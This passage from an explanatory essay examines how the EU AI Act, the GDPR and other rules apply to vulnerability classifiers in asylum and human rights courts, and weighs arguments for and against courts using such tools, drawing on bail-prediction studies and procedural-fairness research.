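| Files documents under fixed headings such as "medical records" | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Recognises that a new case is about asylum and not tax | Exempt as a procedural or preparatory task |
| Groups cases that describe similar facts, and does nothing else | Possibly exempt as a preparatory task |
| Recommends whether an appeal is admissible | High-risk, even if court staff review the recommendation |
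| Flags the appellant as vulnerable | High-risk |
| Reads the judge's draft judgment and lists facts in the file that it does not address | Exempt as an improvement to completed human work |

The draft's chapter on asylum is stricter than its chapter on courts. Under the asylum chapter, a system that uses the content of a live case to prioritise issues or flag evidence remains high-risk, so it is doubtful that a system that groups asylum appeals by their facts would be exempt. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess the parts together if their combined output influences individual decisions.

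The vulnerability classifier could meet one of the four conditions and still be high-risk, because any Annex III system that profiles people is high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. According to the draft, sorting people by known traits such as age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because profiling involves some prediction or judgement. The company could not convincingly use this distinction to argue that its software merely labels texts when the label appears on a named person's file and leads the registry to treat that person differently.

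The closest official example supports this reading. The AI Act Service Desk describes systems that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of human trafficking from signs such as missing documents or travelling with an unrelated adult. The Service Desk treats these systems as profiling, so they cannot qualify for the exemption. They predict future harm, while the court's classifier assesses a person's present situation, but both infer someone's vulnerability from personal data.

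The last row of the table suggests a different design. Software that pointed out that a draft judgment did not mention a medical report could help an appellant without labelling anyone, and it would not influence the judge's first view of the case. However, an exempt system does not have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, bias and human oversight. A court that chose this design would have to require those safeguards in its contract with the company.

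Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. This could happen when a clerk uses a general-purpose chatbot to look for vulnerable appellants. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical help, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A court could therefore become responsible for proving that a model meets the Act's standards without access to information about how it works.

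### When the duties begin

The Act's duties on Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

A system that was on the market or in service before December 2027 generally has to meet the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The asylum court probably counts as a public authority. If so, it could start using the classifier in November 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

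The regulation's preamble extends this grace period to other units of the same type and model, so the company could supply its software to one court in 2027 and to others in 2028 under the same grace period. Replacing the language model inside the software might well be a significant change, although the regulation does not specifically address that case.

### Data and bias

Article 10 of the Act requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

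A company that trained the classifier only on VECHR, the Strasbourg dataset, would struggle to meet this standard. VECHR has few migration cases and consists of finished judgments, whereas an asylum file contains interviews, medical reports and letters from lawyers. The company would need labelled files from the court or from similar courts.

The Act does not specify which measure of equality a provider must use. It also sets no minimum recall, although Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A provider could therefore report equal precision across groups while the system missed far more vulnerable people in one group than in another. Technical standards may narrow the choice of measure, and the court can specify one when it buys the software.

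Comparing recall for Kurdish and other appellants, for example, requires knowing which appellants are Kurdish. Data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data and usually forbids processing them without a specific legal ground. The original AI Act provided such a ground for detecting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The July amendment moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

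Several conditions apply:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The organisation must restrict access and reuse, and protect people's identities with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- It may not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
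- Its records must explain why the processing was necessary.

The new ground became available on 27 July 2026, well before the high-risk duties begin, so the court can already use it to test a classifier. Article 4a permits deployers to use this ground but expressly does not oblige them to look for bias, and a court that has never recorded ethnicity would still have to collect that information. The ban on sharing sensibly protects asylum seekers, but it could also keep out independent researchers, who would then have to rely on the court's own figures.

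### Transparency and human oversight

Article 13 requires the provider to give the court instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and help staff interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the system performs for particular groups. The provider does not have to give this information to the appellants. The court has a separate duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist with decisions about them.

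Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The court must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this expressly requires anyone to read a sample of unflagged files to find people whom the classifier missed. The court's general duty to monitor the system arguably covers such sampling, but writing the requirement into the registry's procedures would be safer.

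Before using the system, a public body such as the court must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The court must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, what harm could result, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A useful assessment for the asylum court would consider what happens to a torture survivor whose file the classifier does not flag. After the July amendment, the court may refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

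The law requires only limited outside checks. For most Annex III systems, including those for courts, the provider certifies its own compliance, and no independent body has to test the system first. High-risk systems must be registered in an EU database, but asylum systems are listed in a section closed to the public, so an appellant's lawyer may not find the classifier there.

National authorities supervise AI systems used in courts, even where the same company built both the software and the general-purpose model inside it. The authorities may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can ask these authorities for a system's documentation. If an equality body suspected that the classifier was overlooking one ethnic group, it could request the documentation to find out what testing the company had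 done.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

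Suppose the classifier does not flag a woman who has survived torture, and her hearing takes place a year later than it might have. She could ask what role the software played, and the court might answer that the registry gives priority to flagged cases and hers was not flagged. It is less clear whether the court must also explain why the software did not flag her case. The article refers to the elements of "the decision taken", which may mean the registry's decision and not the model's output. The court might also deny that it had taken any decision, since her file stayed where it was in the queue. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of the right, because the people a sorting tool misses are the ones who most need an explanation.

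The starting date is uncertain too. The July amendment postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The more natural reading is that nobody can use the right before then.

### The Strasbourg Court

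The European Court of Human Rights belongs to the Council of Europe, and EU institutions have no authority over it. The Court sits in France, but the Council of Europe's immunity would prevent French and EU regulators from enforcing the AI Act against it. If the Court built a vulnerability classifier for the applications it receives, any safeguards equivalent to the Act's would have to come from the Court's own rules.

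The separation also affects complaints about national courts. The asylum seeker cannot go to Strasbourg merely because a court broke the AI Act. She would have to show a violation of the Convention. The Strasbourg Court does not apply the fair-trial guarantees of Article 6 to asylum proceedings, so she would have to rely on other rights, such as the right to an effective remedy under Article 13 or the protection from discrimination under Article 14. Within the EU, Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights does guarantee her a fair hearing before the national court.

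Complying with the AI Act would not protect a state from a finding by the European Court of Human Rights that it had violated the Convention. In *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005), the Court held that it would presume a state had respected the Convention when the state did no more than carry out a strict obligation under EU law. The AI Act does not oblige any court to use a classifier, so a state that chose to introduce one could hardly rely on this presumption.

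### Automated decisions under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that is based solely on automated processing. Exceptions apply, for example, where national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. Decisions based on health or ethnic data face tighter limits. An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee formally approve whatever the machine recommends.

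The Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, since the lender would not know how the agency had produced it.

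By the same reasoning, the flag in the asylum court could count as a decision if the registry relies on it heavily. The argument is strongest for unflagged files, because nobody looks at them before they join the ordinary queue. The appellant would still have to show that the delay affected her significantly, which should be easier for someone in detention than for someone living safely with relatives.

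In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

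This comes close to requiring faithful explanations. A language model's fluent account of why an appellant is not vulnerable would meet the requirement only if it described what had determined the output. The asylum court could instead rerun the software with the medical report included and, if the software then flagged the file, tell the appellant that including the report would have changed the result. The company could not refuse to disclose information just by calling its method a trade secret. It would have to give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which would weigh the trade secret against the appellant's right to know.

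Both cases concerned private companies, and it is harder to establish how far they apply to courts. The GDPR applies to courts, but data protection authorities cannot supervise what courts do in their judicial capacity. The Court of Justice interpreted "judicial capacity" broadly in 2022, applying it to a court that had let a journalist see case documents. It probably also covers deciding which appeals to hear first. National law can also restrict people's data rights to protect judicial independence and proceedings. The asylum seeker may have to raise her objection with the court that used the classifier, or on appeal, rather than with the data protection authority.

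Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive on data processing for law enforcement. It also restricts fully automated decisions and forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on special categories of data such as ethnicity.

### Rules outside EU law

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on artificial intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and then binds the states that have ratified it. These states must respect equality throughout an AI system's life and assess the system's effects on human rights. People must be able to obtain enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially informed. The treaty does not let individuals bring complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, although the Court might use it when interpreting the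 European Convention on Human Rights.

The Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems is not binding, but it deals more directly with classifiers. It urges developers to prevent discrimination between groups, especially when they use sensitive data, and to make their methods accessible, understandable and open to outside audit. It encourages better search tools for case law but advises "the most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, published in December 2025, are also voluntary. They call for non-discrimination, explainability, auditability and human oversight, and cover individual judges as well as the organisations that run courts.

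The judiciary of England and Wales updated its guidance to judges in October 2025. The guidance warns that AI output reflects errors and biases in the training data, and it does not recommend AI for legal research or analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue in their name. They are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a party might never learn that a judge consulted a model.

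The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from 9 October 2026, addresses senior judges and the officials who introduce tools for them. It promises that AI will support judicial decisions without replacing them, subject to "strict safeguards and robust testing". For classifiers, this commitment is more useful than advice to individual judges, who cannot measure a system's recall from their own cases. But it is a policy statement and does not give parties a new right to see the test results.

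Colombia has gone further on disclosure. In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court reviewed a judgment about the medical costs of an autistic child, in which the judge had quoted answers from ChatGPT. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached a decision on proper legal grounds before consulting the chatbot. But it held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, and it set out principles that include transparency, equality, privacy, verification and human control. Judges who use such a tool must disclose this and explain how they used it. The Court also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2024.

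In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted an AI policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. It binds judges and staff, who can face disciplinary action if they break it. They may use only approved tools and must record every use. The policy also forbids using AI to reach findings, grant relief or write judgments.

| Rule | Binding? | Equality and bias | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force | States must respect equality and prohibit discrimination | People must get enough information to contest a decision |
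| Council of Europe ethical charter | No | Developers should prevent discrimination between people and groups | Methods should be understandable and open to audit |
| UNESCO guidelines | No | Courts should avoid discriminatory systems | Systems should be explainable and auditable |
| England and Wales guidance | No, but judges should follow it | Judges should watch for biased output | No general duty to disclose preparatory work |
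| Colombia, T-323 | Yes, as constitutional precedent | Use of AI must respect equality | Judges must disclose and explain their use of AI |
| Kerala policy | Yes, for district courts | People must supervise the tools and check their output | Courts must record each use |

The same vulnerability flag could therefore be lawful in one court and forbidden in another. A Kerala judge who adopted it as a finding would break the policy, however accurate the model was. An EU judge could consider it under the AI Act if the provider and the court had met their duties. A Colombian judge would have to disclose the flag and decide independently whether the person was vulnerable.

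## Should courts use classifiers in human rights cases?

The AI Act and similar rules regulate how a court may use a classifier, but they do not require any court to adopt one. Some writers think a court should adopt a classifier whenever it outperforms human judges. Others object that software makes a procedure less fair, however accurate it is, or that it ties human rights law to past decisions. A more cautious group would limit classifiers to research, helping applicants and checking files that a court might otherwise overlook.

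### Human judges as the yardstick

Winter argues that judicial AI only has to outperform human judges, not be perfect, and that courts may have a duty to adopt it if it does.

Differences between human judges strongly support this argument. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) compares US immigration judges who each decided at least 100 asylum cases between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years. In San Francisco, one judge refused 1.3 per cent of applicants and another 91.6 per cent. In New York, refusal rates ranged from 3.2 to 92.6 per cent. The authorities say they assign cases at random within each court. If so, each judge should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims, and differences this large must come mainly from the judges.

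Comparing the two most extreme judges exaggerates the problem, especially in a court with 50 judges, like San Francisco's. Some judges also hear specialised lists of cases. But the number of judges explains only part of the gap. El Paso and Tucson had five judges each, and the strictest and most lenient were 66 percentage points apart in El Paso and 16 in Tucson. The figures do not apply directly to Strasbourg, where judges decide disputed cases in panels.

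*Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that an applicant's chance of asylum also depended strongly on having a lawyer, on the judge's gender and on the judge's previous job. It recommended better training and stronger appeals. TRAC reports that an official effort to reduce the disparities seemed to work, at least while it lasted. Inconsistent judging is therefore a reason for reform, but software is only one possible reform.

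Judges also seem to use less of the case file than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best matched the bail decisions of three quarters of participants. Other studies suggest that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming less likely to grant a request because they have just granted the previous one.

### The New York bail study

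Winter's main evidence that software can do better is the New York bail study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated letting their model decide whom to jail before trial. They report up to 24.7 per cent less "crime" with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9 per cent fewer people in jail with no more crime.

"Crime" here means missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The longer working paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), also reports that the same model would have reduced new arrests by 11.1 per cent.

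These estimates have to overcome what D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls the selective labels problem. Researchers have to test a new system on data that the old system produced. If a judge jails a man before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges:

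1. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released. The records show how all of these people behaved.
2. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so stricter judges had seen similar defendants.
3. The next most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6 per cent of defendants, and missed court dates fell by 9.9 per cent.
4. The researchers then let the model choose whom else to jail from the group in step 1, starting with the riskiest. It achieved the same 9.9 per cent fall by jailing only an extra 2.8 per cent of defendants.

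This comparison doesn't require guessing how people who stayed in jail would have behaved, but the headline figures do, because the model would have released some of those people. The researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges had released. They then tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom even the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court.

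| Held constant | What fell | Main estimate | Most pessimistic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants jailed | Missed court dates | 24.7% | 14.4% |
| Rate of missed court dates | Share of defendants jailed | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Even the lower figures are large. The judges' mistakes were also fairly obvious. They released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and 56 per cent of those released missed a court date. Winter cites an analysis by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the rest of the record.

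According to the published abstract, the model can achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities, but it reduced them only when the researchers limited how many Black and Hispanic defendants it could jail. Without that limit, the jail population would have been 90.1 per cent Black or Hispanic, compared with 88.9 per cent under the judges, a difference that could be chance. The limit added few missed court dates, but an American court that imposed one would be using race explicitly and would probably face a constitutional challenge.

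Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, which made fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether replacing every decision was better depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct. Other tools have done worse than judges. In Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations would have led to more errors than the judges' own decisions and would have been unnecessarily harsh. Kleinberg and colleagues also assumed that judges would always follow the model, which field trials give little reason to expect.

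### No later outcome to check

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law reduces it to a prediction. They warn that it would be foolish to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also consider factors such as retribution and remorse. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) distinguishes more generally between models that predict a fact and models that predict how people would judge it.

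A human rights finding is a judgment of the second kind. Researchers can check whether a released defendant came to court, but no later event will show whether a prisoner's treatment was degrading. The Court settles that question in its judgment, which researchers then use as the label. If a model disagrees with the Court, they count that as the model's error, even if the Court was wrong. A model can at best match the judges on this measure, so researchers cannot use it to find out whether the model passes Winter's test.

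Deportation cases do require a prediction, because the Court asks whether the applicant would face a real risk of ill-treatment in the destination country. But if the Court stops the deportation, nobody finds out what would have happened. This is the selective labels problem again, and here there aren't thousands of comparable cases to help solve it, as there were in New York.

A supporter of Winter could still cite another result from the bail study. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges instead of predicting missed court dates. Releasing people according to its ranking worked better than the judges' actual decisions, achieving roughly half the improvement of the main model. Whatever had swayed judges in individual cases, beyond the recorded facts, was apparently mostly noise. A model trained on Strasbourg judgments might similarly reduce inconsistencies such as the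 one between two Maltese detention cases, in which the Court treated one Somali woman as vulnerable but not two others in much the same position.

This is a good argument for consistency, but consistent decisions can repeat the same mistake. The New York researchers knew the imitation was an improvement because they could check who came to court. In Strasbourg, a judge who departs from the usual pattern may have been careless or may have noticed something important in the file, and there is no comparable record to show which. Averaging judges' decisions also preserves any bias most of them share.

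### Being heard

Comparing error rates may also be the wrong approach. In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) argues that biased software and biased judges are not equivalent, because software also affects how fairly a court hears people.

The argument draws on social psychology. In laboratory studies by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, participants thought a procedure was fairer when the parties controlled how they presented their evidence and arguments, whatever the result. Later research by Tom Tyler found that people want an authority to let them state their case, be neutral, seem to be trying to be fair, and treat them with respect. People who consider a procedure fair more readily accept a decision that goes against them.

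Peluso Lopes argues that software threatens this in several ways. Judges who have to give reasons may adjust their thinking as they write, but a model does not examine itself this way. A faulty system can also repeat one error many times. For example, the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 900 people who ran local branches because it relied on faulty data from its Horizon accounting system. Human checks may be weak too. Canadian practitioners told one researcher that they did not consider risk tools reliable but liked using them because the tools protected them from blame. Officials may also follow a tool's advice when it fits a stereotype and override it when it does not, which would add the machine's bias to their own.

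Judicial independence is a further concern. Peluso Lopes imagines a company leaving an unfavourable line of cases out of its search tool, with the judge unable to notice. Winter worries that if advanced AI replaced most judges, the courts would lose democratic legitimacy, and legislatures might leave them less and less discretion. That would be especially damaging in human rights cases, where courts have to be able to rule against the state.

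Some of these points count more against particular uses of software than against classifiers in general. Horizon was an accounting system, and the scandal mainly supports independent testing and letting defendants see the evidence. On the point about reasons, Winter replies that judges may rationalise decisions they reached on other grounds. Perceived fairness is important, but it cannot be the only standard. Psychological research has found that people value a chance to speak even when it is unlikely to change the result, so a court could seem fair by listening politely and ignoring what it heard.

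How much a classifier affects someone's chance to be heard depends on what the court uses it for, and Peluso Lopes agrees that no single answer covers every system. A prisoner whose complaint has waited two years in a general queue is not being heard, and a model that brings his file to a lawyer's attention gets him a hearing sooner. The procedural objection is strongest against tools that can reject a complaint before anyone reads it, because the applicant then gets no hearing at all.

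### Old judgments and a living Convention

In 2021 Robert Spano, then President of the Strasbourg Court, said that the Court was considering algorithmic tools for registering new applications. The Court had more than 65,000 open applications at the time. Fikfak (2021), in *What Future for Human Rights?*, responded that a model trained on the Court's past decisions would reproduce their flaws, and that feedback could make the problem worse.

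The Court calls the Convention a "living instrument", meaning that its interpretation develops as society changes. But machine learning assumes that new cases will resemble old ones. Fikfak and Laurence Helfer call the resulting tendency status quo bias in Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025). For example, the Court hardly mentioned vulnerability under Article 3 before the late 1990s, so a model trained in 1995 would have learned to ignore it.

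Feedback could make this worse. Suppose 1,000 applicants are vulnerable, 100 of them in a way that the Court has only just begun to recognise. A model trained on older judgments finds 80 per cent of the familiar cases and 20 per cent of the new kind. If the Court then discusses vulnerability only in the cases that the model flagged, its judgments will contain 720 familiar examples and 20 new ones. The new kind makes up 10 per cent of vulnerable applicants but less than 3 per cent of the examples from which the next model learns. That model will probably recognise it even less often.

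Past cases are also unevenly spread among states. In the 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues, "Ukraine" was among the words the model associated with a violation of Article 3. Fikfak looked at all 2,868 Article 3 cases in the Court's database. The Court had found a violation in 87 per cent of those against Ukraine, compared with 90 per cent for Russia and 94 per cent for Romania. Ukraine may have stood out only because of which cases the researchers sampled. Using every case would not solve the problem, because a few states account for a large share of them.

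Defenders of classifiers can answer that precedent also makes human judges conservative. Developers can retrain a model, or give a language model the text of a new ruling without waiting for hundreds of labelled examples. Winter suggests that AI might even detect changing social norms better than judges, who learn about them from the news and a narrow circle of people. But a court would still have to decide whether a change in opinion should change the law.

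A court that uses a classifier to sort files needs to check unflagged files at random anyway. These checks would also help with feedback, because any new kinds of vulnerability that lawyers find can be added to the next training set. Outcome prediction is harder to fix, because a model that predicts from old judgments will tend to predict against an applicant who asks the Court to depart from them.

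Fikfak and Helfer take a similar position. They support software that digitises documents, applies fixed rules to simple questions of registration and admissibility, or groups repetitive complaints. They reject using algorithms to predict whether a state has violated a treaty. International human rights courts are a last resort and their decisions are nearly always final, so an applicant wronged by a software error would have nowhere to appeal.

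### Research, applicants and second looks

Some of the people who build these models take a similar view. In the ethics statement of their 2023 paper on Strasbourg outcomes, Santosh and colleagues write that they "do not advocate for the practical application" of such systems by courts. They wanted to test how closely a model's handling of legal text could match an expert's, and they see their research as a way to make data-driven legal systems more transparent and accountable. However, their code is public, so a court could still use it.

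Researchers can also use classifiers to study judges' decisions. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues used machine learning to predict how US asylum judges would decide, in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*. They treated their success as a warning, because a case whose outcome can be predicted early may not be getting a fair hearing. No applicant's case depends on such a study, and a court could use it to find where its own decisions need attention.

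Using a classifier to help applicants is risky because someone without a lawyer may believe a wrong prediction that they have no case, and never apply. The Court would not know that this had happened.

A court could also have staff sort the applications as usual, then use a model to search the ordinary queue for people whose vulnerability staff might have missed. A lawyer would reread those files. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated something similar for bail, a warning that appears only when a judge is about to release a high-risk defendant. At one setting, the warning reduced missed court dates by 11.8 per cent and put an extra 2.9 per cent of defendants in jail.

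That warning could only lead a judge to take away someone's liberty. The same model could instead alert a judge who was about to jail a low-risk person. The safety of a tool that can change decisions in only one direction depends partly on which direction its designers choose.

### Adding and removing protection

The safest way for a human rights court to use a classifier is to add protection. The table compares a classifier that gives files a second look and can only move them up the queue with one that filters files and can move them down or reject them.

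| | Can only move a file up | Can move a file down or reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks a vulnerable applicant | The applicant waits about as long as before | The applicant may lose priority or the whole case |
| The model wrongly marks someone as vulnerable | A lawyer rereads the file unnecessarily | The file keeps a place it did not need |
| How the court discovers mistakes | Lawyers see every wrong flag, and a sample of other files reveals some of the missed cases | Staff have to reopen files that the court has finished with |

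The last row shows another form of the selective labels problem. If a filter rejects an application, nobody investigates the facts, so the court cannot learn whether the complaint was sound.

Adding protection in a crowded court makes other files wait longer. In 2025 the Strasbourg Court decided about 154 applications per working day. If every file took the same amount of work, moving 500 to the front would delay the others by about three days. That delay seems small if the people moved forward would otherwise have waited a year. Moving 15,000 files, roughly a quarter of the present backlog, would delay the others by nearly five months. A second look therefore works only if the model flags fairly few people.

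It also works only if staff keep reading files as carefully as they did before. If lawyers start to assume that an unflagged file contains nothing urgent, they will read it less carefully, and the tool will weaken the protection it was meant to strengthen. A court under pressure will be tempted to allow this, because a second look adds work and the main way to save time is to leave files unread.

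Delay harms applicants, so the case for a filter should be taken seriously. In 2025 the Court earmarked 22,750 applications for a single judge. If software could reject the hopeless ones, lawyers would have more time for prisoners and asylum seekers with strong claims. But if it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the 22,750, nearly 230 people a year would lose what is often their last remedy, and they would be the least likely to come to anyone's attention.

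Fixed rules, such as the deadline for applications, are the best candidates for a filter because anyone can verify the result. But a program that only counted the months could have rejected the applicant in *Mocanu v Romania* whose long delay the Court excused because he was vulnerable. The Court could let software count the months and still have a person read the explanation for the delay before rejecting an application.
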